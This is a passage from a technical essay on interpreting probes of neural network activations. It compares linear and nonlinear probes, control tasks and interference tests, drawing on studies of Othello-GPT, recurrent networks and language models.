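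In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the Othello pieces as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was. This cut the error rate of the best linear probe from 25% to 0.4%.

Converting one set of labels into the other takes an XOR. Let m be 1 if the piece on a square belongs to the player about to move, and let t be 1 if that player is white. The piece is black when exactly one of m and t is 1. If we plot m against t, the four cases are the corners of a square and the two black cases are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the white ones. An MLP can do it with two hidden units, because

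ReLU(m − t) + ReLU(t − m)

is 1 for a black piece and 0 for a white one. Its success therefore shows that the activations contain ownership and turn, and not that the model has worked out the colour, unless the XOR also has a direction of its own.

The size of the linear probes' error fits this account. On average, about half the squares are occupied, so a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every piece would be wrong on about a quarter of all squares.

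Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses these directions. They added the vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations to flip a piece, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Li and colleagues' more complicated edits, which used gradients from a nonlinear probe, averaged 0.12.

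If a linear representation requires a fixed vector, "mine" has one and "black" does not, because the vector for "black" reverses with every turn. If we split the positions by turn, linear probes for "black" should work in both halves with opposite signs, just like the probes for "country". We therefore can't use this split to distinguish a feature stored nonlinearly from a label computed from linearly stored features.

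We can even describe the puzzle's classifier as linear. Let s be 1 for texts about food and −1 for others, and let q be 1 for texts that mention a country and −1 for others. The four positions in the table are then

2s − sq.

The product sq is 1 when food and country are both present or both absent. If we count sq as a feature, the axis is exactly the sum of two features, each with a fixed vector, and "country" becomes a label computed from those two features.

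The redescription of Othello-GPT has more support than that of the classifier. In Othello-GPT, the alternative feature can be read with 99.6% accuracy, and changing it changes the moves. On the classifier's axis, texts where the product sq is 1 lie at −3 and 1, and the others lie at −1 and 3, so no single threshold can read the product. No single threshold can read "country" either, but the classifier has an output for "country" and none for the product. Readability and interventions therefore give us some grounds for preferring one list of features to another, although Nanda and colleagues remark that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder". If we didn't require such evidence, we could redescribe a nonlinear encoding as linear by adding enough combinations of features to the list.

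### Magnitude codes in recurrent networks

Some networks appear to distinguish features by the size of a vector instead of its direction. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and its only memory is a single list of numbers, so that list must hold the whole sequence before the network starts to repeat it.

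In the smallest networks, with 48 or 64 numbers, each symbol has much the same direction wherever it occurs, and its position in the sequence determines its size. Csordás and colleagues illustrate the idea with a toy model in which each symbol is 0.4 times as large as the one before. The sequence "a, b, c" becomes

f = a + 0.4b + 0.16c,

where a, b and c are the vectors of the three symbols. The largest contribution comes from "a", so the network outputs "a" first. It then receives its own output as input and subtracts that vector, which leaves "b" as the largest. They call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

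Linear probes fail badly on this layered encoding. In networks with hidden states of 64 numbers, a linear probe that had to output the whole sequence at once scored 1% and an MLP scored 4%, while a probe designed to remove the layers one at a time scored 97%. The linear probe's score is below the roughly 3% expected from guessing a single symbol, so these scores almost certainly count complete sequences, and the linear probe may have read many individual symbols correctly. The full sequence was encoded, but the MLP could rarely recover it, so comparing only the linear probe and the MLP would have suggested that the information was missing.

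Csordás and colleagues present the onion as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, that models store all their features linearly, and Lee and colleagues list it as one in their survey. It is less clearly a counterexample under the definition f = Az. In the toy model, the feature "the second symbol is b" is a fixed vector, because it adds 0.4b whatever the other symbols are. The trained networks come close to this. When Csordás and colleagues replaced one symbol by adding the difference between two learned vectors, scaled only according to position, a network with 64 numbers produced the intended sequence 87% of the time.

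On this reading, which is an inference and not the paper's own, the onion is an extreme case of superposition. The features "b is first", "b is second" and "b is third" have parallel vectors with lengths 1, 0.4 and 0.16. Although the features are stored linearly, a linear probe can't read "b is second", because it would have to give a high output for 0.4 and a low one for both 1 and 0.16, which no single threshold allows.

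The networks don't always use this code. With 512 numbers, a linear probe recovered 97% of sequences. Even with 64 numbers, it recovered 89% when the network was trained without receiving its own outputs as input. Peeling depends on that feedback, so the network had to learn a code that works without it.

### Circles and helices

Language models arrange some concepts in circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the circles for days and months by grouping similar dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders. They then asked models questions such as "Which day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In early layers, replacing only the day's position on the circle changed the answers almost as much as replacing all the activations at the day's token.

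A linear probe can read a feature encoded on a circle if it has the right target. If day k of the week lies at the angle 2πk/7, one linear probe can read the cosine of the angle and another can read the sine. Engels and colleagues located the circle this way. They explain in a footnote that the features are "linear" because they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and "non-linear" only because that subspace has more than one dimension.

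A linear probe can do poorly on the same circle when the target changes. If we number the days from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday and train a linear probe to predict the number, the best possible R² is only 0.66, even on a perfect circle with no noise. Monday and Sunday are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the numbering, so the probe predicts 3 for Monday and 5 for Sunday. A linear probe could recover both of the circle's coordinates exactly, but it makes errors here because the day number is not a linear function of them.

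Whether a yes-or-no probe works on the circle also depends on the label. A probe pointing at Monday returns 1 for Monday and 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, so a threshold of 0.81 separates Monday from every other day. A probe for "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" fails if it can use only these two dimensions, because a straight line can only separate adjacent days from the rest.

If we treat each day as a separate feature, the circle may be a linear encoding. Each of the seven features could add a fixed vector to the activations, and the vectors could happen to point to places on a circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) in effect tested the fixed-vector criterion in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They took short web excerpts ending in the name of a day and made seven versions of each, one for every day, with the preceding text unchanged.

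In Llama-3.1-8B, activations for the same day were scattered, typically lying 0.65 times the circle's radius from their centre. Subtracting the average of each excerpt's seven versions reduced this distance to 0.23. About seven-eighths of the scatter, measured by squared distance, was therefore a shift shared by all seven days. The change from "Monday" to "Tuesday" is nearly the same vector in every context, though the remaining eighth may reflect some dependence on context.

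Gupta and colleagues also tested whether positions between days on the circle carry meaning. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" move the activations slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle stores time continuously. But Gupta and colleagues found that "very rainy" causes shifts of a similar size. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a step of the same length in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. They concluded that the circle is better understood as seven separate states. They caution that the result may not apply to concepts that vary continuously, since days take only seven values.

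Numbers have a more elaborate shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activations for a number a between 0 and 99 as a weighted combination of a itself and the pairs

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A helix combines a straight line with a circle, and this fit combines one line with several circles. It describes representations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B.

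To test whether GPT-J uses this helical structure for addition, researchers ran the model on one sum, replaced the activations for its first number with those for another, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. The score rose by 8.34 with the other number's actual activations and by 7.21 with a nine-term helix approximating them. It rose by 6.13 with an approximation using nine principal components and by 3.09 with a polynomial. The helix did worse than the principal components on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it probably leaves out some of what the model stores about numbers.

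Kantamneni and Tegmark report no failed linear probe, and the helix formula gives little reason to expect one for basic properties of numbers. The helix is a nonlinear function of the number a, but it is a linear combination of nine simpler features, and a linear probe might read any of them. One of these features is a itself. Another is the cosine with period T = 2, which is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so a linear probe could read parity directly.

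### Curves that a linear probe can read

A linear probe can do well even on a strongly curved code. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last line break. A linear probe predicts this number after the first layers with an R² of 0.985, even though the model stores it along a curve, so a high R² is not enough to show that a code is straight.

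Gurnee and colleagues averaged a language model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 in a line of text. The averages traced a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions captured 95% of the curve's variance. Changing the activations within those six dimensions was enough to change where the model inserted a line break. They suggest that a curve helps the model tell similar counts apart. Separating 150 counts clearly on a straight line would require some very long vectors, while a curve can keep the vectors at similar lengths.

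The curve does affect more specific probes. Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 linear outputs, one for each character count. Each output is highest near its own count and falls on either side, but rises again slightly at counts further away. They call this ringing, and it results from fitting many points into few dimensions. They note that ringing on a curve corresponds to interference between features in superposition. The same unwanted output can therefore be described as an effect of curvature, if we treat the character count as one graded feature, or as interference, if we treat each count as a separate feature.

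Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) made a similar point with a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They passed points in a square through a fixed nonlinear function and then through a small neural network, and tried to recover the two coordinates with a linear probe. The probe reached an R² close to 1 on an untrained network with random weights once the network had about 100 units. Only about 20% of the variance in the network's activations was a linear function of the coordinates, and the activations of a wide network formed a saddle-shaped surface when plotted. After training with a penalty on large weights, that share rose to 99% and the surface became flat. The probe did equally well on both networks, so its accuracy could not distinguish the curved representation from the flat one.

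Linear probes sometimes do worse than nonlinear ones on language models. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested probes that predicted in advance whether GPT-OSS-20B, set to reason at length, would succeed at a task. Linear probes had an AUC of 0.64 and MLP probes 0.76. This gap does not show whether the model stores the prediction along a curve, in a direction that depends on context, or as separate linear parts that the MLP combines.

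## Comparing linear and nonlinear probes, with control tasks

The 0.12 difference between those two AUCs is a probe gap, the amount by which a nonlinear probe beats a linear one on the same feature, data and metric. It is easy to measure when a linear probe performs poorly, because it takes only one extra probe. A large gap may not mean that the model encodes the feature nonlinearly, although *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) states as a rule that a large gap "indicates nonlinear encoding at that layer".

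The gap in that study can be large even when a trained linear probe could find the concept. The study's linear score comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an earlier layer and checks whether the right word ranks first. Its nonlinear score comes from the same procedure after a trained MLP has corrected the activations. If the layer stores a concept along a fixed direction that the output matrix doesn't map to the right word, the logit lens misses the concept, but the MLP can move it to a direction that the matrix does map to that word. Even a gap between two trained probes, though, wouldn't show whether the linear probe errs because of interference or nonlinear encoding.

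### Why both explanations predict a gap

A nonlinear probe can outperform a linear one whether the linear probe's errors come from nonlinear encoding or from interference, so the gap in accuracy between them can't distinguish the two explanations. If the model encodes the feature nonlinearly, a nonlinear probe can follow the curve or use a different direction in each context. If the model stores all features linearly, the probe's hidden units can respond to the interfering features and cancel their contribution. For example, an MLP probe for "French" might have a hidden unit that responds to Paris, food and accented letters together and lowers the probe's output. Barin-Pacela and colleagues explain that when a layer compresses many features into few dimensions, a boundary that is flat in terms of feature values can become curved in terms of activations.

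Interference can also cause errors without producing any gap. Suppose a layer stores "French" and "formal" along the same vector, so that its activation in that direction is

f = z₁ + z₂,

and each feature is present in half of the texts, independently of the other. An activation of 0 means neither and 2 means both, but 1 means exactly one of them, and nothing in the layer shows which. The best possible decoder is right 75% of the time and has an R² of 1/2. A linear probe achieves both figures, because the best prediction of z₁ is simply f/2. The gap is zero on every metric, although interference causes all the errors.

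Each combination of results therefore fits both explanations:

| Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | If the model stores features linearly | If the model encodes the feature nonlinearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | Interference is weak, or the probe's weights avoid it | The code still advances steadily along one direction |
| poor | good | The nonlinear probe filters out interference, or computes the label from several stored features | The nonlinear probe follows the code |
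| poor | poor | Interference has destroyed the information | The code is too intricate for this nonlinear probe |

The last row also covers features that the layer doesn't encode at all. The onion code of the small recurrent networks belongs there too, since the MLP could rarely decode it.

The choice of metric can create or remove a gap between linear and nonlinear probes, as it did for the two features stored in opposite directions. A reported gap therefore means little without its metric, and for rare features both R² and AUC are worth reporting.

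A small gap is not good evidence of linear storage either. In simulations by Kutluozen and colleagues, a linear probe could read a curved representation almost perfectly. The curved representation differed from a flat one in its backward score, the share of the variance in the activations that a linear function of the features explains. Training alone doesn't guarantee a high score. A network trained without a penalty on large weights scored only 0.78, even though its linear probe had an R² of 1.000. A low backward score shows that the chosen features don't linearly explain most of the variance in a layer, but it doesn't show why, because curvature and other features both add variance that the chosen features can't explain linearly. In a language model with thousands of superposed features, the backward score for any one of them would be low even if the model stored all of them linearly.

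### What different nonlinear probes add

"Nonlinear probe" covers very different tools, and we learn more if we know the simplest one that closes the gap.

The smallest step beyond a linear probe is to pass its output through a single threshold, as in ReLU(⟨b, f⟩ + c). This can improve R², but it can't improve how the output ranks texts. If it closes the gap, there is a direction along which the texts were already in roughly the right order, and the linear probe's outputs were only the wrong size. Interference can produce this pattern. Shi and colleagues place three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with at most one active at a time. The tied readout for the first feature returns its strength when it is active, and minus half the active feature's strength when one of the others is active. A ReLU sets the negative outputs to zero, so it recovers the first feature's strength exactly.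 If exactly one feature is active on each input and strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best linear probe has an R² of 0.89.

But a threshold can also succeed without interference from an unrelated feature. A model might store time relative to a deadline along one direction, with values that are negative before the deadline and positive after it. "Days overdue" is 0 before the deadline, so it is a ReLU of the stored value, and a linear probe gets it wrong. We could equally say that the model stores "days overdue" and "days remaining" in opposite directions and that they interfere, so we can't tell from the threshold's success which description is better.

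We can write the squares and products that a quadratic probe uses as fᵀQf, where Q is a symmetric table of weights, one for each pair of dimensions. Any such table has a set of perpendicular axes u₁, u₂, … and eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … for which

fᵀQf = λ₁⟨u₁, f⟩² + λ₂⟨u₂, f⟩² + …

The eigenvalues give some idea of the shape the probe has found. One dominant eigenvalue means that the label depends on the distance along one axis in either direction, as in the country puzzle. Two equal eigenvalues with the same sign mean that it depends on the distance from the centre of a plane. Two equal eigenvalues with opposite signs mean that it depends on a product of two weighted sums, because for perpendicular unit vectors p and q

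⟨p, f⟩⟨q, f⟩ = ½⟨u₁, f⟩² − ½⟨u₂, f⟩², with u₁ = (p + q)/√2 and u₂ = (p − q)/√2.

We would expect a product like this for a label such as "black" in Othello-GPT, which is an XOR of two linearly stored features. This is a reason to look for linear probes along p and q, but the product has the same form when the feature's vector reverses with context.

A quadratic probe can filter out interference if the features are sparse. For the opposed pair f = z₁ − z₂, the formula (f + f²)/2 gives the right value of z₁ except when both features are present, just as a ReLU does. The quadratic probe loses this ability if every feature is present in half of the texts, independently of the others. Switching every feature between present and absent then turns each text into an equally likely one with the opposite labels. If f = Az, the switch also reflects the activations through a central point, so squares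 and products measured from that point are the same for both texts. These terms therefore can't help predict the labels, and the best quadratic probe has exactly the same R² as the best linear one. The same symmetry means that no quadratic probe can correctly classify all eight combinations in the "happy" example.

A quadratic gap is therefore evidence against pure interference when all the features involved are common and roughly independent. That may be true in a small controlled dataset, but in a language model most of the interfering features are probably rare. Q is also large, with about 6.4 million separate entries for 3,584 dimensions, so researchers usually have to reduce the activations to a few directions first and may discard the feature in the process.

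A kernel probe classifies a new activation vector by a weighted vote of all the training examples, in which nearby examples usually count most. If it succeeds, the activations of texts with the same label lie close together at some scale. This is true both of superposed features that fall on separate points and of features encoded as curves or rings, so the result is little help in working out how the information is stored. A kernel probe is more useful for showing that the activations still contain the information when simpler probes have failed.

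An MLP probe's success is the hardest to interpret, because an MLP with enough hidden units can approximate almost any boundary, and much of what it computes may not be in the model. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Hänni and colleagues that a suitable random hidden layer is enough to make every pairwise AND of the input features readable by a weighted sum. An MLP probe can therefore detect "French and about food" even if the model has never combined the two. Using fewer hidden units helps, because if two or three are enough, we can look at what each responds to. But an MLP that detects a combination may be computing that combination itself, or it may have memorised the training data. The possibility of memorisation led to a separate kind of control.

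### Hewitt and Liang's control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. At the time, researchers were citing high probe accuracy as evidence that language models had learned grammar, and Hewitt and Liang asked how much of the grammar the probes had learned themselves. They studied ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, on text from the Penn Treebank, a corpus with hand-checked grammatical labels.

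The first real task was to predict each word's part of speech from a set of 45 tags. For the matching control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags. A word kept its tag in every sentence, so "equipment" might be tagged as a past-tense verb throughout. A probe can learn these labels because they are consistent, but it has to memorise them word by word, since one word's tag doesn't help predict another's. It can only guess the tags of words that don't appear in the training text.

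The second task was to predict, for each word, the position of the word it depends on grammatically, such as the verb that governs a noun. The control task randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A weighted sum over one word's activations can't score pairs of words, so the simplest probe here was bilinear, meaning its score is linear in either word's activations when the other's are held fixed.

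Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives results for ELMo's first layer, in percent. The standard probes have no regularisation, and the standard MLPs have 1,000 hidden units.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
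| Part of speech | MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP with weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

On parts of speech, the MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. The MLP could easily have gained its small advantage on the real task by memorising words. The gap on dependency edges was larger, at 3.3 points, but much of it depended on how the probes were regularised. With settings chosen for high selectivity, the bilinear probe reached 91.0%, ahead of the MLP with one hidden layer at 90.5%, though an MLP with two hidden layers still reached 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang concluded from the MLPs' advantage on this task that a bilinear function can't read some of the information about sentence structure.

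Smaller hidden layers made MLP probes more selective, and so did weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, mostly failed to improve selectivity. It works by randomly switching off parts of the probe during training.

Hewitt and Liang also compared the probes' mistakes. The MLP was better than the linear probe at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". But it often labelled words such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, where the correct tag was singular. They suspect that the MLP detected a plural ending and a proper noun separately and combined the two, which the linear probe was less able to do. If they are right, the nonlinear probe added errors by computing a combination that the task didn't require.

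High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe's accuracy comes from memorising words, but it doesn't explain why a linear probe fails. A selective MLP that beats a linear probe could be filtering out interference or reading a nonlinear code, and a control task with random labels doesn't test for either.

Subtracting the control score may hide a gap between the linear probe and the MLP that interference causes. Suppose the layer stores each word as its own fixed vector. To read the control labels, a linear probe would need weights whose dot product with each word's vector matches that word's random label. With many more words than dimensions, it usually can't do this for every word, while an MLP can come much closer. Some of the MLP's advantage on the control task may therefore come from its ability to separate overlapping vectors, which also lets it filter out interference on the real task.

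### How large the gaps are in newer models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) applied the method to 25 models, from BERT to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. They probed each layer for a word's inflection (such as plural or past tense) and its lexeme (the dictionary word it belongs to, so "walk" and "walked" share a label). The linear probe was a regression with a small penalty on its weights, and the MLP had 64 hidden units. For the control, they gave each distinct word form a random label.

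The MLP's advantage over the linear probe is usually much larger on lexemes than on inflection. Li and Subramani tested 19 models on English. Halfway through the network, MLP accuracy minus linear accuracy ranges from −1.6 to +1.1 percentage points on inflection. On lexemes, the MLP is ahead in 17 of the 19 models, with a median gap of 7.8 points and a maximum of 29.1.

Li and Subramani then compared selectivities instead of accuracies. Their "linear separability gap" is the MLP's selectivity minus the linear probe's, which we can rearrange as

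(MLP gain on the real task) − (MLP gain on the control task).

The table shows the parts of this calculation for two of the models at half depth, with all figures in percent or percentage points.

| Model and property | Real task, linear → MLP | Control task, linear → MLP | Selectivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, inflection | 97.4 → 97.7 | 49.2 → 56.3 | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, lexeme | 79.6 → 85.7 | 65.0 → 77.8 | −6.7 |
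| Qwen2.5-1.5B, inflection | 95.9 → 95.6 | 37.0 → 30.9 | +5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, lexeme | 61.0 → 90.1 | 49.3 → 80.5 | −2.1 |

At this depth, the selectivity gap is negative for all 19 models on lexemes and for 17 on inflection. Li and Subramani take negative values to mean that the MLP uses its extra capacity to fit spurious correlations instead of linguistic structure. Turkish is an exception, with positive gaps in several model families, especially for lexemes.

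A negative value means only that the MLP gained more on random labels than on real ones. On inflection this is almost inevitable, because the linear probe's 97.4% accuracy leaves only 2.6 points to gain, while the control task leaves about 50. The positive value for Qwen2.5-1.5B is not good evidence of nonlinear encoding, because the MLP was slightly less accurate than the linear probe on the real task. Its selectivity was higher only because it was much worse at memorising the random labels.

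For lexemes, the control task is too similar to the real one. A word form nearly always determines its lexeme, so the real task, like the control task, is mostly mapping word forms to labels. If a layer stored the identity of every word perfectly, a good probe would score close to 100% on both tasks, and its selectivity would be close to zero. We therefore can't conclude from low selectivity that the 29-point gain on Qwen2.5-1.5B is spurious. The gain may come from memorising, filtering out interference among thousands of words, or reading a nonlinear code.

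Some of the raw gaps also reflect how the probes were built and trained. On the final layer of GPT-2 Small, the MLP identifies 7.5% of lexemes and the linear probe 53.0%. The MLP has to pass its input through 64 hidden units before choosing among many lexemes, while the linear probe has no such bottleneck. On the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the MLP is 66.6% accurate on inflection and the linear probe 91.3%. Inflection has few enough categories for 64 hidden units to reproduce the linear probe, so the MLP probably trained badly. If an MLP can fall about 25 points short for such reasons, a gap of a few points in either direction isn't worth explaining until both probes have been tuned.

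*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) probed language and vision-language models for directions, angles and orientations. Nonlinear probes could raise overall accuracy, but the differences between models and the rise and fall in accuracy across layers stayed the same. The choice of probe may therefore matter little to a researcher who wants to know where in a network some information appears, though it matters much more for explaining the remaining errors.

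### What control accuracy measures

Hewitt and Liang's method assumes that only the probe can learn the control task, so that control accuracy measures the probe's own capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) found that control accuracy also depends on the model being probed. Li et al. gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag and trained the same probes on pre-trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The MLP's control accuracy was 69.6% on the pre-trained model and 45.7% on the random one, and the linear probe's was 48.8% and 35.8%.

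The problem is clearer with the third method in the study. This method trains a short sequence of artificial input vectors that prompt GPT-2 to name the label itself, without a separate probe. On the random network, it scored 13.1% on real parts of speech, barely above the 12.6% from always giving the most common tag, which suggests that the method adds little knowledge of its own. Yet on the trained network it reached 74.5% on the control task, the highest of the three methods, which gave it the lowest selectivity.

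Control accuracy therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can identify words from the layer. For example, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was 71.2% accurate on the control task on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second, and they suggested that word identity is harder to read from the second. Comparing two probes on one layer holds the layer fixed, but the gap in selectivity between them can still vary across layers because word identity is easier to read from some layers than from others.

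In the same study, an MLP probe outperformed a linear probe by 0.6 to 10.8 points on five tasks. But the MLP read a learned mixture of all of GPT-2's layers, while the linear probe read only the last layer. Some of the difference may come from the earlier layers rather than from nonlinearity, so these are not probe gaps in the strict sense.

### Description length and information

Li and Subramani mention two other ways to deal with a probe's capacity, both from 2020. One is Voita and Titov's description-length probing, which measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, sender and receiver train the same probe on all the labels so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. A label takes −log₂ p bits if the probe gave it probability p, so labels the probe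 predicted more confidently take fewer bits.

In an invented example, half of 1,000 texts are French. The first 100 labels take one bit each to send, because there is no probe yet. If the probe then typically gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 on the next 100 texts, those labels take 32 bits. If it reaches 0.95 on the remaining 800, those take 59 bits. The total is 191 bits, compared with 1,000 without a probe. When a probe needs many examples before it predicts well, the early blocks take more bits, so random word labels take many bits to send even if a large MLP memorises them in the end.

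If an MLP gives a shorter total description length than a linear probe, it has found a regularity that it can learn from fairly few examples. This is better evidence than a difference in final accuracy, because it makes memorisation less likely. But an MLP can learn both the pattern of interference among a few features and a simple nonlinear encoding from fairly few examples. The comparison therefore shows which probe describes the labels more compactly, but it doesn't show why the linear probe did worse.

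The other alternative is the information-theoretic approach of Pimentel and colleagues. It treats probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much knowing the activations reduces our uncertainty about the label. The uncertainty left after a probe's predictions gives a lower limit on that reduction. A better probe gives a tighter limit, so on this view there is no reason to prefer a simple one.

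Mutual information stays the same under any reversible transformation of the activations, even one that bends a straight line into a spiral, so it can't distinguish linear from nonlinear storage. It only indicates whether the information is present at all. Probing can show that the information is present but can't prove that it's absent, because a better probe might recover more of it.

### Ordinary causes of probe error

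Several duller causes of error can also create gaps, and each has its own check.

Wrong labels limit any probe's measured accuracy. If a probe is truly wrong on 2% of texts and 3% of the labels are wrong independently, the measured error is 0.02 × 0.97 + 0.98 × 0.03, or 4.9%, most of which comes from the labels. To check for this, someone can relabel a random sample of the texts without seeing the probe's answers. The sample has to include texts that the probe seemed to get right, since correcting only its apparent errors would overstate its accuracy.

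A label can also be consistent and still miss the intended property. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) labelled Python code with the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. The count includes brackets inside comments and quoted text, so Jiang calls the label "bracket counting" rather than nesting depth. Even a perfect probe for true nesting depth would appear to make errors on such labels.

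Jiang's data also illustrate class imbalance. Only 7 of the 16 possible counts occurred in 2,000 pieces of code, and a few were much more common than the rest. Overall accuracy differed by up to 0.55 from balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class and so gives rare classes equal weight. Researchers can check for the effects of imbalance by reporting both accuracies and the errors for each class. In Li and Subramani's data, rare lexemes and rare inflections accounted for most of the errors.

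The easiest way to detect a shortage of training data is to plot a learning curve. We train the probe on 1,000 examples, then 2,000, then 4,000, and plot the test error. If the error is still falling at the largest size, it is partly due to too little data. Each probe needs its own curve because an MLP may need more examples than a linear probe to reach its best accuracy. The MLP can therefore do worse than the linear probe at 1,000 examples and better at 100,000, even though the activations haven't changed.

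Over-regularisation produces errors that look like interference, some of which are. A probe often needs larger weights to cancel an interfering feature, and a penalty on large weights discourages this. For example, the "cat" probe (1, −0.75) is longer than the vector (1, 0) of the feature it reads. As the penalty grows, the direction of a ridge regression probe, the kind Li and Subramani used, approaches the difference between the average activations of the two classes, which makes no correction for interference. The remedy is to retrain the probe with a wide range of penalties. If a weaker penalty lowers the error on both training and test data, the original probe was too constrained. A gap between a heavily penalised linear probe and a lightly penalised MLP is not informative.

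Normalisation can make a linear encoding mildly nonlinear. Many language models rescale the activations before each block of computation. RMS normalisation divides them by their root mean square, and layer normalisation also subtracts their average first. Suppose the "French" feature adds the same vector to the activations of every French text, but one text activates so many features that its activation vector is twice as long as another's. After normalisation, the "French" vector is half as long in the first text as in the second. The feature's vector now depends on the context, so the encoding is nonlinear by the fixed-vector criterion.

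This rescaling can change R², AUC and the output of classifiers with nonzero thresholds. With RMS normalisation, a classifier whose threshold is exactly zero gives the same answers before and after, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of a weighted sum. If a linear probe is trained on both versions and works before normalisation but not after, the rescaling is the cause. Both versions are valid to probe, because normalisation is part of how later layers respond. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on transformer architecture, lists normalisation among the reasons adding a vector at one layer doesn't have a simple linear effect in later layers.

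Researchers can also easily probe a normalised layer by mistake. Jiang points out that the usual software option for saving the hidden states of Pythia models applies the final normalisation only to the last entry. A sudden change in the probe gap at the last layer might therefore come from how the software saves activations. In Mamba models, one of the two outputs of each block lags a full block behind the activations a researcher would probably want.

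### A control for interference

A control task pairs real activations with meaningless labels. To find out how large a gap interference alone would produce between linear and nonlinear probes, we need meaningful labels and artificial activations built to encode features linearly.

We can generate such data from f = Az + ξ, using as many dimensions as the real layer has. The number of active features per text, and their strengths, should match what a sparse autoencoder finds on the real layer, and ξ should have about as much variance as the autoencoder leaves unexplained. One artificial feature stands in for the feature under test and occurs as often as that feature does in the real data. We then train the same linear and nonlinear probes as before, with the same number of examples and settings, and repeat the procedure with new random directions to see how much the gap varies.

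Interference is enough to explain the real gap if it lies within the range of the artificial ones, but random interference is not enough if the real gap is much larger. The artificial data may still lack something, most likely the tendency of certain features to occur together. Taking whole lists of feature values from real texts, instead of drawing each value separately, would keep that tendency. A second set of artificial data should contain a feature with a known nonlinear code, to confirm that the nonlinear probe can find one with the number of examples available.

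The calculations for random feature directions suggest that the control would show almost no gain in AUC from a nonlinear probe when all features are equally strong. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions and 100 such features active, a linear probe already has an AUC above 0.9999. Random interference would lower the AUC to 0.64, the linear score on GPT-OSS-20B, only if the feature's vector were about 8% as long as the others. A feature could be that weak, but an MLP could then raise the AUC to 0.76 only by estimating and subtracting much of the contribution from about 100 stronger features. Training an MLP on artificial data would show whether it can do this.

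The result would depend heavily on the assumed number of active features, which nobody can yet measure directly in a language model, so it is better to run the control over a range of values and report how many active features it would take to reproduce the gap. Interference is a plausible explanation if that number is 80, but if it is 5,000, something else is probably contributing.

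## Testing whether co-active features account for the errors

Artificial data can show how large a gap interference could produce between linear and nonlinear probes, but not whether interference caused a particular probe's errors. Co-activation analysis tests this by checking which other features were active on the inputs the probe got wrong. If interference is the cause, the cross-talk formula should predict how far off the probe is on each input.

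### From errors to predicted contributions

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the probe, then freeze its weights b and its threshold.
2. Run it on held-out texts and record how far each output is from the average output for texts with the same label. We can call this distance, positive or negative, the text's deviation.
3. List the other features active on each text, with their values. These usually come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which also supplies a direction dⱼ for each feature.
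4. Multiply each feature's value by its overlap with the probe, ⟨b, dⱼ⟩, and add up the results. After subtracting the average sum for texts with the same label, we have the predicted deviation.
5. Measure how well the predicted deviations match the actual ones. Repeat the calculation with random directions in place of the dictionary's, and again with the real directions but with the lists of feature values shuffled among texts that share a label.

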